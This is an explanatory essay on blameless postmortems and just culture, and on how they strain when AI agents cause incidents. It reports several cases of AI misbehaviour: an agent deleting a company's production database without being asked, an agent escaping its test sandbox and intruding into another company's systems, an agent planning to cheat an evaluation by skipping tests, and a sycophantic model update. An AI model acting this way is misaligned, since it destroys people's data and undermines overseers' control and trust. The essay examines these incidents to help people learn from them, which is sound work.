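# Blameless postmortems for AI agent incidents

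## Agents, incidents and the companies involved

A blameless postmortem is a written review of how conditions produced a failure, conducted without looking for someone to punish. Engineers who run large online services use them routinely, and aviation and medicine have similar reviews. The format suits some recent failures poorly. In April 2026, an AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act on other computer systems) deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, although nobody had asked the agent to do so.

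Normally, a single employer runs a postmortem and relies on an interview with the person who acted. Can the process still work when the actor is a model and the people involved work for several companies?

### How an agent works

Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, uses "agent" to mean a model that directs its own steps and tool use. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic explains that an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats, whereas a simple chatbot answers once and stops.

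In an invented example, the office manager at a land surveying firm opens an agent product and types, "Tidy up the shared drive, it's nearly full." A program called the harness combines this request with standing instructions from the product's makers and a list of available tools (list a folder, open a file, move a file, delete a file), then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to carry out. The first tool call is probably a request to list the folders. The harness runs it, adds the listing to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which returns the next tool call. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, or until the harness pauses for the office manager's input.

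The model never touches the drive directly. Changes happen only when the harness passes on a tool call, and the permissions determine which calls it passes on. In Anthropic's own products, a user can set each kind of action to run freely, to wait for approval or never to run. Suppose the surveyors' agent may read and move files freely but needs approval to delete them. After forty minutes of sensible work, it requests approval to delete sixty-one folders, including one that nobody has opened since 2019 and whose contents look like duplicates. The office manager, who has been clicking "approve" all afternoon, clicks it again. That folder held the only record of a boundary survey that a homeowner needs for a court hearing next month.

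Requiring a user's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The harness also affects how well the model works. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, cites an early demonstration with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. On a standard set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% when it answered in one go and 95.1% when a loop let it work in repeated steps. The higher score beat that of the newer GPT-4 answering in one go. Liu recommends evaluating the model and harness together. Similarly, a description of an accident such as "the model deleted the folder" is incomplete without details of which harness was running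 and with which instructions and permissions.

### Who controls what, and who can see it

Five parties have some connection to the lost survey.

| Party | In the example | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Training, and through it the model's general behaviour | Text going into and out of the model, with the time and the account |
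| Integrator | The company that sells the file-tidying agent | The harness: standing instructions, tools, default permissions | The harness's logs, if it keeps them |
| Operator | The surveyors | The task, the files and accounts it opens to the agent, the approvals | Its own drive, and the agent's messages on screen |
| Infrastructure supplier | The company that hosts the drive | How deletion works, how much one login unlocks, the backups | A valid request from a known customer |
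| Injured third party | The homeowner | Nothing | That the survey is gone |

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out how European Union law divides the chain differently, into model providers, system providers and deployers. These correspond roughly to the first three rows. The meaning of "deployer" varies between sources, however. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) it means the company that adapts a trained model for a particular use, which is the integrator here, while in the EU's scheme it means whoever puts the finished system to work.

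In the PocketOS incident, a different party filled each role. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database, and the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS faced a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the customer's computer and sent a properly authenticated deletion request, which Railway's system carried out as it would any other. Railway could not tell from the request that the customer had not wanted a deletion. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the work required, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create. He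 also concedes that a person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the agent's request took effect immediately. The post is partly an advertisement for Railway's safety features, but these two admissions are more credible because they run against the company's interest.

Railway's partial view is typical. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what each side can see when an agent calls a model over the internet. The company hosting the model sees the calls and the account behind them, but not the agent's tools, the machine the agent runs on or what the agent does to anybody else's systems. The victim sees the damage and the traffic, but cannot tell from these which model was involved or whose account was used.

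The main example is from 2026, when an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and began reconstructing what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigating teams made contact. The case was easy in one respect, because OpenAI was both the agent's developer and its operator.

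One company often holds two of the roles, as Anthropic does as both developer and integrator of Claude Code. Still, the developer and integrator are usually different companies. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* surveyed 30 prominent agent products and found that most ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only the leading American laboratories and Chinese developers used their own models. In some cases, the operator downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, so the developer sees nothing.

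The bottom row of the table matters even though it is empty. Drawing on earlier research, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?* that people harmed by AI incidents are often not users of the system. The homeowner did not choose the agent or see its permissions, and has no contract with three of the four companies above.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

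- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and Perset and Aranda classify it as a hazard. Hazards also include standing conditions, so the surveyors' agent was a hazard as soon as it could delete files that existed nowhere else.

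Not everyone draws the line at actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts a "near harm event" as an incident, and a second collection, AIAAIC, includes events that only potentially cause harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. (Statutes have narrower definitions again, built to trigger reporting duties.)

The choice of definition affects which events get reviewed. Suppose the storage company in the example keeps deleted files for thirty days, and a junior surveyor notices the gap on the third day and restores the folder before the homeowner hears of it. Suppose too that the firm holds a postmortem after every AI incident. This event is a hazard under the OECD's definition, so the firm would not review it, but it is an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, so someone would have to write it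 up. The harmless and harmful versions differ only in the storage company's retention setting. Both involve the same vague request, reflexive click and overly broad permission, which a reviewer would want to change.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents reported in the news, classes the event as an incident because the harm was real and not just potential. Railway later recovered the data, but the outage had already happened. Railway's website offered a 48-hour window for reversing deletions, which did not then cover the route the agent used but now does. If it had, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion, and the same conduct might have been classed as a hazard or never reached the news. Press coverage can also affect the label. Language models classify the articles for the monitor, and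 if they classify two of three articles about an event as describing a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

The broader definition looks better for learning, and mature high-risk industries systematically collect near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also point to the difficulty of counting incidents, which a broad definition makes worse. Nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or hundreds.

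### What "no one intended harm" covers

"Use" in the OECD's definition of an AI incident includes deliberate misuse, so fraud committed with an agent counts as an incident. Blameless postmortems are suited to a smaller class of events, because they assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, which is an absurd assumption to make about a fraudster.

Chocron and colleagues treat harm as unintentional when the operator did not seek it, which is a workable starting point. They add that this describes only intent and leaves open how severe the harm was and whether the operator is responsible for it.

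Some incidents happen because the instructions are wrong or too loose. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Others happen because the agent has more access than the job needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine was unusable.

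An agent can also misread its situation. Another user in Anthropic's examples said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Words like "misread" need some care because they can suggest a human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues use similar terms (observation, understanding and decision) only for visible flaws in what an agent outputs or does, and they do not assume such a mind behind them.

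The remaining source is training, which may introduce a fault long before anyone types a request. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the problem. Training can also teach a model reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests. In the most extreme case, a model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic lists this as a possible reason for a dangerous action, but said it did not see it in practice at the time. Such an event would still count as unintended, because no person would have wanted the harm.

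Operator misuse, sabotage and prompt injection are outside the scope. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the agent will read. The programmer Simon Willison, writing in August 2026, treats accidental damage by agents and prompt injection as separate safety problems, and worries more about prompt injection. Chocron and colleagues count a hijacked agent as unintentional harm because its operator meant well. That suits their purpose, which is tracing an agent to an account whose owner may or may not be hiding. In a blameless review, however, reviewers have to ask about the intentions of everyone whose conduct they examine, including the attacker in a hijacking.

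The people involved in an incident can find it hard to tell an accident from sabotage. Suppose the surveyors' folder had contained a text file reading "Everything in here can go", and the agent had deleted the folder because of it. The deletion would be an accident if a colleague had written the note years ago about some other files, but sabotage if a departing employee had written it last week, hoping that someone or something would act on it. The agent's tool calls could be identical in both cases, so the transcript (the record of the agent's run) would not show which it was, and the surveyors would have to start their review without knowing.

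## Blameless postmortems in software operations

Software engineers borrowed the blameless review from medicine and aviation, where mistakes can kill people. Two texts describe their version. John Allspaw wrote one in 2012 for the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace, and later reposted it on his own blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. The other is *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's term for keeping large online services running.

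For Allspaw, a postmortem is blameless if the engineers involved can give a detailed account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Google's definition requires reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. A company that privately believed its engineer had been careless could meet Allspaw's definition by keeping a promise not to punish the engineer, but it would not meet Google's.

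### From trigger to publication

Google advises teams to decide before anything breaks which events will require a postmortem. Its common triggers are any data loss, downtime beyond a set threshold, intervention by an on-call engineer, slow recovery, and a failure of monitoring to raise the alarm. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for one. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes a looser test, in which staff meet after a significant incident whose outcome surprised them. Several of these triggers would cover events that harmed nobody, so a team can review a near miss without first deciding whether it counts as an incident.

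Google's *Example Postmortem* fills in the company's template for an invented outage. After the discovery of a new Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a Shakespeare search service rises 88-fold and the service goes down for 66 minutes. The impact section lists an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue. The minute-by-minute timeline gives usernames for most of the repair work, but none for the 15:34 entry, which records a serious arithmetic error on a whiteboard.

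The fictional engineers trace the outage to a combination of two conditions. Each search for a word missing from the index leaked a small amount of computing resources, which nobody had noticed because such searches were rare. Then many people searched for a word that appeared only in the new sonnet and so was missing from the index. The template also has a heading for luck, where the engineers note that members of a mailing list already had a copy of the sonnet.

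Nine action items follow, each with a type (such as "prevent" or "mitigate") and an owner. *Postmortem Action Items* (2017), by Lunney, Lueder and Beyer of Google, explains how to write items that get done. "Make sure engineer checks that database schema can be parsed before updating" is a poor item because it relies on somebody remembering and can never be marked complete. Adding an automatic check is better. Every outage that users noticed needs at least one high-priority item, and nobody should assign work to another team without discussing it with them first.

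Senior engineers then review the draft, checking whether the analysis of causes went deep enough and whether the plan fits that analysis. Google circulates the finished document widely inside the company, and its companion workbook, in a chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*, suggests sharing it with customers too. The workbook contrasts a bad postmortem with a good one. The bad one, published four months after the incident, includes the action item "make humans less error-prone". The good one came out within a week, while people still remembered the details.

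### The argument for blamelessness

The argument for blameless postmortems has four premises: the people nearest a failure know most about it, fear of punishment keeps them quiet, their choices made sense given what they knew, and changing the conditions they worked in prevents more failures than punishing them does. The premise about fear has the best evidence, though that evidence is mixed.

Allspaw calls engineers the most expert people in their own errors and wants them heavily involved in choosing the fixes. But engineers can be wrong about why they made an error. Etsy (2016), a post introducing the company's guide for debriefing facilitators, describes a debriefing about a nine-minute outage. An engineer, Phil, said he just hadn't been paying attention, and the group was ready to write down "engineer error" and move on. The facilitator asked him to go back through what he had done.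 Phil had waited for the automatic tests to finish and had read the results as zero failures. When he put the results page on the big screen, a colleague read the number as eight. The page used a small italic font with slashed zeros, and most people in the room had misread it too.

Phil's explanation was wrong, but only he could have told them what he had looked at and what he thought it meant. The person nearest the failure has information that others lack, but doesn't necessarily know the cause. Etsy therefore collects several accounts. In another debriefing, engineers each drew the system as they understood it, and the drawings together gave a fuller picture than any one of them.

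Allspaw describes a cycle that begins when a company punishes an engineer for an outage. Out of fear, other engineers start keeping details to themselves. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. Logs may make this silence less harmful in software than on a hospital ward, but they would not have shown that Phil had read an eight as a zero, only when he released his change.

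Amy Edmondson found evidence for the premise in hospitals, though she had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals, using patient charts, daily visits and confidential reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the rate was higher where staff rated their manager and their unit more highly. The correlation between the error rate and ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly.

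Edmondson thought it more likely that staff in well-led units were readier to report mistakes than that they made more of them. Two findings support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart reviews also found. A second researcher, who had not seen the error or survey data, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager had made her feel "on trial".

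The study covered only eight units, however, and the more direct measures of fear correlated less strongly with detected errors. The correlation was 0.55 for a score of willingness to report and 0.44 for a question about whether the unit holds mistakes against people, and neither was statistically significant. Edmondson also could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected, so her study cannot show that openness makes patients safer.

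*Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, a much larger survey with almost 6,000 responses, gives the premise weaker support. A non-punitive response to error correlated at only 0.116 with how often staff said that events were reported, while feedback and communication about errors correlated at 0.378. Squaring these correlations shows that a non-punitive response is associated with about 1% of the variation in reporting, and feedback with about 14%. The survey measured staff impressions rather than counts of reports, and correlations don't establish what causes what. Still, the results suggest that many people stay quiet because nothing happens when they speak up. A company that promises not to punish anyone but ignores what they report will probably get few reports.

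The premise that people's choices made sense is the weakest one, as Allspaw states it. He argues that an action must have made sense to the engineer at the time, because otherwise the engineer wouldn't have taken it. That is true of almost any deliberate act, including driving home drunk, so it is not evidence that the engineer acted reasonably.

It works better as a correction for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once you know how it turned out. Anyone who knows about the court hearing will see the folder's age as an obvious warning, but when the surveyors' office manager clicked "approve" on the deletion that afternoon, it was one line in a long list. A reviewer who assumes that the click made sense has to find out what the screen showed and what the manager expected to happen. In an example from Google's workbook, an executive insists that someone must have known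 the plan was a bad idea, and a colleague redirects the meeting by asking whether there were any warning signs and why people might have dismissed them.

PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that sells incident-response software, warns that confirmation bias will lead reviewers who start out thinking an individual is at fault to find support for that view. The same bias presumably works in the other direction, so reviewers who assume that everyone behaved reasonably may overlook someone who didn't. This is one reason a just culture keeps sanctions for recklessness.

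Google's version of the remaining premise, about conditions, is that you can't "fix" people but you can fix systems. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new hire, or a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m., could have made the same mistake. If so, dismissing the person leaves the same conditions in place for whoever gets the job next. Allspaw rejects deterrence because he thinks it rests on the belief that individuals, and not situations, cause errors. This seems too quick, since both can contribute, and some people would surely take more care if their job depended on it. Better objections to deterrence are that fear also produces the silence described above, and that it does little for people who don't know they are making a mistake, like Phil when he saw a zero.

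### Do postmortems prevent repeats?

Changing conditions works better than punishing people only if the changes are made and work. Google credits its postmortems with fewer outages but gives no figures. Its most concrete case, in the workbook, began when engineers were retiring a rack of servers. Part of the automated process failed, so they ran it again to find out why. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as no restriction. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, because Google's main data centres took over the traffic. Engineers then spent several weeks adding checks. These did not prevent a similar failure on the same kind of machine three years later, but Google says they made it far less extensive. That's plausible, but it is one company's account of two outages.

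Postmortem action items often stall. Lunney and colleagues, drawing on thousands of postmortems at Google, name lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming. Important items that were still open had been waiting almost as long as trivial ones.

Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, studied the same stage at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. They collected 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024, containing 1,362 action items, and compared the resulting work with a random sample of other changes. Engineers completed most of the proposed changes and gave them high priority, but the median one took more than twice as long as other changes. About 30% of the action items linked to no task or code change, which makes it hard to know whether anybody did them. The study measured completion and not recurrence, so it doesn't show whether the finished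 work prevented further incidents.

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) reports that, over one year in a Microsoft email service, 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. One type recurred 11 times in 15 days. If other services are similar, a fix that takes a month will usually come too late to prevent the first repeat of a recurring incident.

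Hospitals have a longer record with a related process called root cause analysis. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations and programmes, has required it for serious events since 1995. Yet researchers have not rigorously studied whether it works, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. That paper also cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that the most common results of these analyses were more training and reminders of existing policy. Both are aimed at staff rather than the system. According to *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*, the same study found that most of the proposed solutions were weak and unlikely to prevent future mistakes.

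There is some evidence that people report more in open workplaces, but very little that the reviews that follow prevent failures. The case for blamelessness in software therefore rests mainly on reasoning and practitioners' experience. None of these studies tested punishment as an alternative, so their results don't favour it.

### GitLab's lost database

GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost part of its main database on 31 January 2017 when an engineer deleted it by mistake. GitLab published its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) ten days later.

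GitLab.com ran on two database servers, a primary that handled the traffic and a secondary that kept a copy. That evening, a surge of activity made the copy fall so far behind that the team had to rebuild it by emptying the secondary's data directory and copying everything across again. The copying tool then hung without explanation. It was waiting for the primary, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't make this clear, and the engineer who later explained it wasn't around. At about 23:30, one of the engineers suspected that files from an earlier attempt were in the way and went to delete the directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

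Somebody ran a command on the wrong server, and most of the postmortem explains why that one mistake did so much damage. There were no usable daily backups, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing. It sent warnings by email, but the mail system rejected them. The team had not switched on disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were enough. Nobody regularly tested the backups, because nobody was responsible for it.

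GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer had copied the database about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The same engineer had stopped the deletion, and GitLab calls them "team-member-1" in its first incident report. Moving the copy back took around 18 hours on slow disks. GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts.

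The postmortem ends with 15 follow-up tasks, including hourly snapshots, automatic tests of the backups, an owner for data durability, and a command prompt that shows more clearly which server an engineer is using. None of them involves disciplining or retraining anyone. GitLab put most of its effort into recovering quickly rather than blocking dangerous commands, since blocking them would guard against only one of many ways to lose data. The engineer had entered their own name in the notes that GitLab later made public and did not mind, but GitLab decided to redact names in future because other people might.

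GitLab's postmortem has at least one gap, since it doesn't mention tiredness, which InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists among the factors. The deletion came late in the evening, after hours of trying to get the load under control, so one would expect a review of conditions to cover tiredness. GitLab may have overlooked the engineer's working day because it was trying to keep attention off the engineer.

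### A role in place of a name

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used a similar style in an August review of two security incidents (METR, 2026). Both involved outside attackers, so neither was purely an accident, but the review is a good recent example of how an organisation can write about its own staff without blame.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public AI models. A flaw in the researcher's app left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker took the key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model developer had given METR for free. METR calls the person "one of our researchers" and never gives a name. It does mention that the researcher had no access to sensitive data, which readers need to know to judge the risk.

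METR then gives three conditions that explain why nobody noticed such heavy use. Staff were used to huge volumes of traffic and odd error messages. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit usage limits. And because the credits were free, there was no natural ceiling on spending and no way to set one. METR's changes mostly address these conditions: spending alerts where possible, wider monitoring with fewer false alarms, a security review before researchers put apps online, and clearer rules about keeping METR's keys off outside machines. METR also immediately cut off all the researcher's access and wiped their laptop. These are ordinary containment steps after a breach, though the researcher may have felt blamed.

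METR's account falls short of Allspaw's standard because it doesn't explain why using a personal server made sense to the researcher. If the approved machines were slow or awkward to use, a stricter rule won't remove the temptation. METR also says that in the other incident, in May, some sensitive data accidentally ended up in a database meant only for less sensitive material, but it doesn't describe how. Withholding a name protects someone, but an account that also omits how the mistake happened leaves out the part that other organisations could learn from.

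### What an agent incident strains

The reviews at Etsy, Google and GitLab relied on three assumptions that may fail when an agent took the harmful step:

- Somebody remembers what happened. Phil could go back to the results page and say what he had seen there. A language model keeps no memory of a run unless the harness saves one, so if reviewers ask it afterwards why it deleted a folder, it writes a new answer from whatever text they give it. The people around the agent do remember, and they may still be afraid to talk.
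- Everyone works for the same employer. GitLab could promise its engineer protection, open all of its own logs and assign all 15 tasks to its own staff. At Google, senior managers can step in when two teams disagree about who should do a fix. Nobody had that authority over PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway together.
- The fault is repeatable. Google's engineers could give their software an empty list again and check that it no longer erased everything. An agent can receive the same request twice and take different steps each time, so a clean second run is weak evidence that anybody has fixed the problem.

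## Just culture and the limits of blamelessness

A reviewer who assumes that everyone acted reasonably has no way to deal with someone who didn't. Aviation and medicine faced this problem before software companies did, and many safety specialists in those fields settled on just culture, a policy that protects people who make or report honest mistakes but keeps sanctions for reckless or malicious conduct.

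The psychologist James Reason introduced the idea of a just culture in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. He called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable" (quoted in Wachter, 2012, *Personal accountability in healthcare*), though people often cite his work as an argument against blaming anyone. Reason thought that a small share of unsafe acts deserve punishment, sometimes severe, and that staff who watch a colleague get away with them lose faith in the disciplinary system. He wanted people to feel safe reporting problems and to know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

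Blamelessness and just culture usually lead to the same result. Neither would punish Phil, the Etsy engineer who read an eight as a zero. They differ when an engineer skips the tests because it's Friday afternoon. Under Google's rule, reviewers would assume the best of this engineer, while a just culture would require someone to check whether that assumption is right.

### Three classes of conduct

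David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, popularised just culture in hospitals by sorting conduct into three classes. The first is human error, such as drifting over the speed limit without noticing, an example Marx gives in an interview with PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. The second is at-risk behaviour, a shortcut that people have convinced themselves is fine, such as not checking a patient's identity twice when time is short. The third is recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is the only class Marx considers blameworthy.

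The table applies the classes to the surveyors' office manager, who approved deleting a folder that held the only record of a boundary survey. The responses come from a decision tree that UMMS (2020), a hospital group in Maryland, adapted partly from Reason's work.

| Class | Response | What might lie behind the manager's click |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Console the person | Meant to click "deny" and hit "approve" |
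| At-risk behaviour | Coach the person | Stopped reading the requests because the first forty were fine |
| Recklessness | Consider corrective action | Knew that the folder held the only copy, and approved anyway to get home early |

Whichever class applies, the hospital group also tells its managers to look for a failure in the system.

Marx's list has changed over the years. The summary of *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"*, his 2001 primer for hospital executives, gives four categories (human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations). Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) counts five in a 2019 version. Two hospitals that follow Marx could therefore be using different categories.

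Reason's method for judging unsafe acts also includes a substitution test. The reviewer imagines somebody else in the same situation, with similar training and experience, and considers whether that person would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishment achieves little, because a replacement would do the same thing. If not, punishment may be justified. The question Google's engineers suggest, about whether a new hire or a sleepy colleague could have made the same mistake, is an informal version. (The test compares people with people, and it's much less clear what a fair substitute for a model would be.)

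Like the punitive systems it replaced, just culture can discourage people from giving an honest account. A log of approvals would show the same click for all three rows of the table, so only the manager can explain what led to it. The manager also knows that one of the possible explanations could get them dismissed, so they will feel safe being honest only if they are confident that the reviewer will put them in the right row.

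That confidence may be misplaced, because ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, finds that hospital leaders can often define the three classes correctly while their personnel policies still punish people unfairly. Knowing the outcome makes the unfairness worse. The Doctors Company, a medical insurer, advises managers to judge the risk in a person's choice and ignore the harm that followed, since luck can determine whether a careful or reckless choice causes harm. By that standard, the office manager should get the same treatment whether or not somebody restores the folder in time.

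### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks the argument over where to draw the line misses the more important question of who draws it. In *Just culture*, he argues that people decide afterwards whether an act was culpable, that their answer depends on what they ask, and that no investigation, however careful, could discover culpability in the act itself (Dekker, 2008).

One of Dekker's examples is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. The same deaths could have prompted questions that a prosecution does not address. Dekker points to how countries check the skills of surgeons from abroad, and to the hospital, where, according to the surgeon's testimony, he had only medical students to assist him.

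Dekker applies the same reasoning to the questions in Reason's decision tree. Whether someone knowingly broke a safe procedure is partly a matter of judgment. People at work constantly adapt written procedures, often because they couldn't finish the job otherwise, and anyone who calls an adaptation a "violation" has already decided that the rule was right and the worker wrong. Definitions of negligence also require interpretation because they rely on words like "reasonable" and "normal."

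When a court judges an incident, Dekker expects people to stop reporting. He cites a 50% fall in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. This is more direct evidence about fear than the hospital surveys provide, though it comes from one episode. Dekker recommends that companies decide in advance who will judge an incident, have someone other than the involved person's manager handle it first, and bring in colleagues who know the work.

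Dekker's argument can be pushed too far. Somebody has to make the judgement, but some judgements are less doubtful than others, and few people would need a long debate about a surgeon who operated drunk. He is more convincing on borderline cases, where a definition helps least.

Dekker's alternative, in the third edition of *Just Culture*, is to hold people to account restoratively instead of retributively. This means finding out who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it, rather than which rule somebody broke and what the penalty should be. In the surveyors' case, the homeowner needs a new boundary survey before next month's hearing, and the firm could arrange one without first deciding whether the office manager was careless. The manager would still be accountable, in the sense of having to explain what happened and help put it right. Dekker thinks blame makes people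 less accountable in this sense because they explain less.

Turner, Dekker and colleagues (2022) report that a restorative approach improved both the recommendations from incident reviews and the experience of the staff involved. Dekker has promoted the approach for years, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Restorative methods are also less useful when someone understands the harm and continues anyway.

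### The case for sanctions

Wachter and Pronovost (2009) had that person in mind in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*. Both are American doctors who had supported the no-blame approach. Their main example was hand-washing. Wachter wrote on The Health Care Blog (2009) that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands between 30% and 70% of the times they should have, even with gel dispensers every couple of feet. His hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his paperwork, but he could go five years without washing his hands and face no consequences.

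For Wachter and Pronovost, "no blame" is a tool for making care safer, to be dropped where it doesn't work. They also worried that if doctors never disciplined each other, politicians and regulators would conclude that the profession was protecting its own, and would step in with cruder penalties. They proposed sanctions only where all of these conditions hold:

- The safety problem is important.
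- There is strong evidence that the practice reduces harm.
- Staff have learned about the practice and the evidence.
- The organisation has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects.
- Staff understand what they will have to answer for.
- There is a fair and open way to check who complies.

These conditions can give the opposite answer to the substitution test. If half of all doctors skip hand-washing, a comparable doctor might well have skipped it too, so the test excuses someone Wachter and Pronovost want to suspend. The test measures what people usually do, which is a poor guide when a bad habit is common across a profession. Wachter and Pronovost's conditions require the organisation to make the right behaviour easy before it punishes anyone for not following it.

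Wachter is less troubled than Dekker by the question of who decides which conduct deserves discipline. When he interviewed Dekker for PSNet, he said he had never heard just culture framed as a dispute about the meaning of justice rather than a practical balance. Yet Wachter also provides some of the best evidence for Dekker's position. American hospitals that disciplined nurses for recklessness tended to spare doctors, who had more bargaining power because most were self-employed and could take their patients, and the revenue, elsewhere.

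### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, does not assign blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a series of weaknesses at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her, discarding her earlier positions each time. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second so the driver could act. By then it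 could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

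The NTSB still named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Vasquez had been looking down for nearly a third of the trip, and records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on her account throughout. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasized Uber's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, calls the official wording surprising because the NTSB names a human's poor monitoring as the probable cause while accepting that humans are very poor at monitoring automation.

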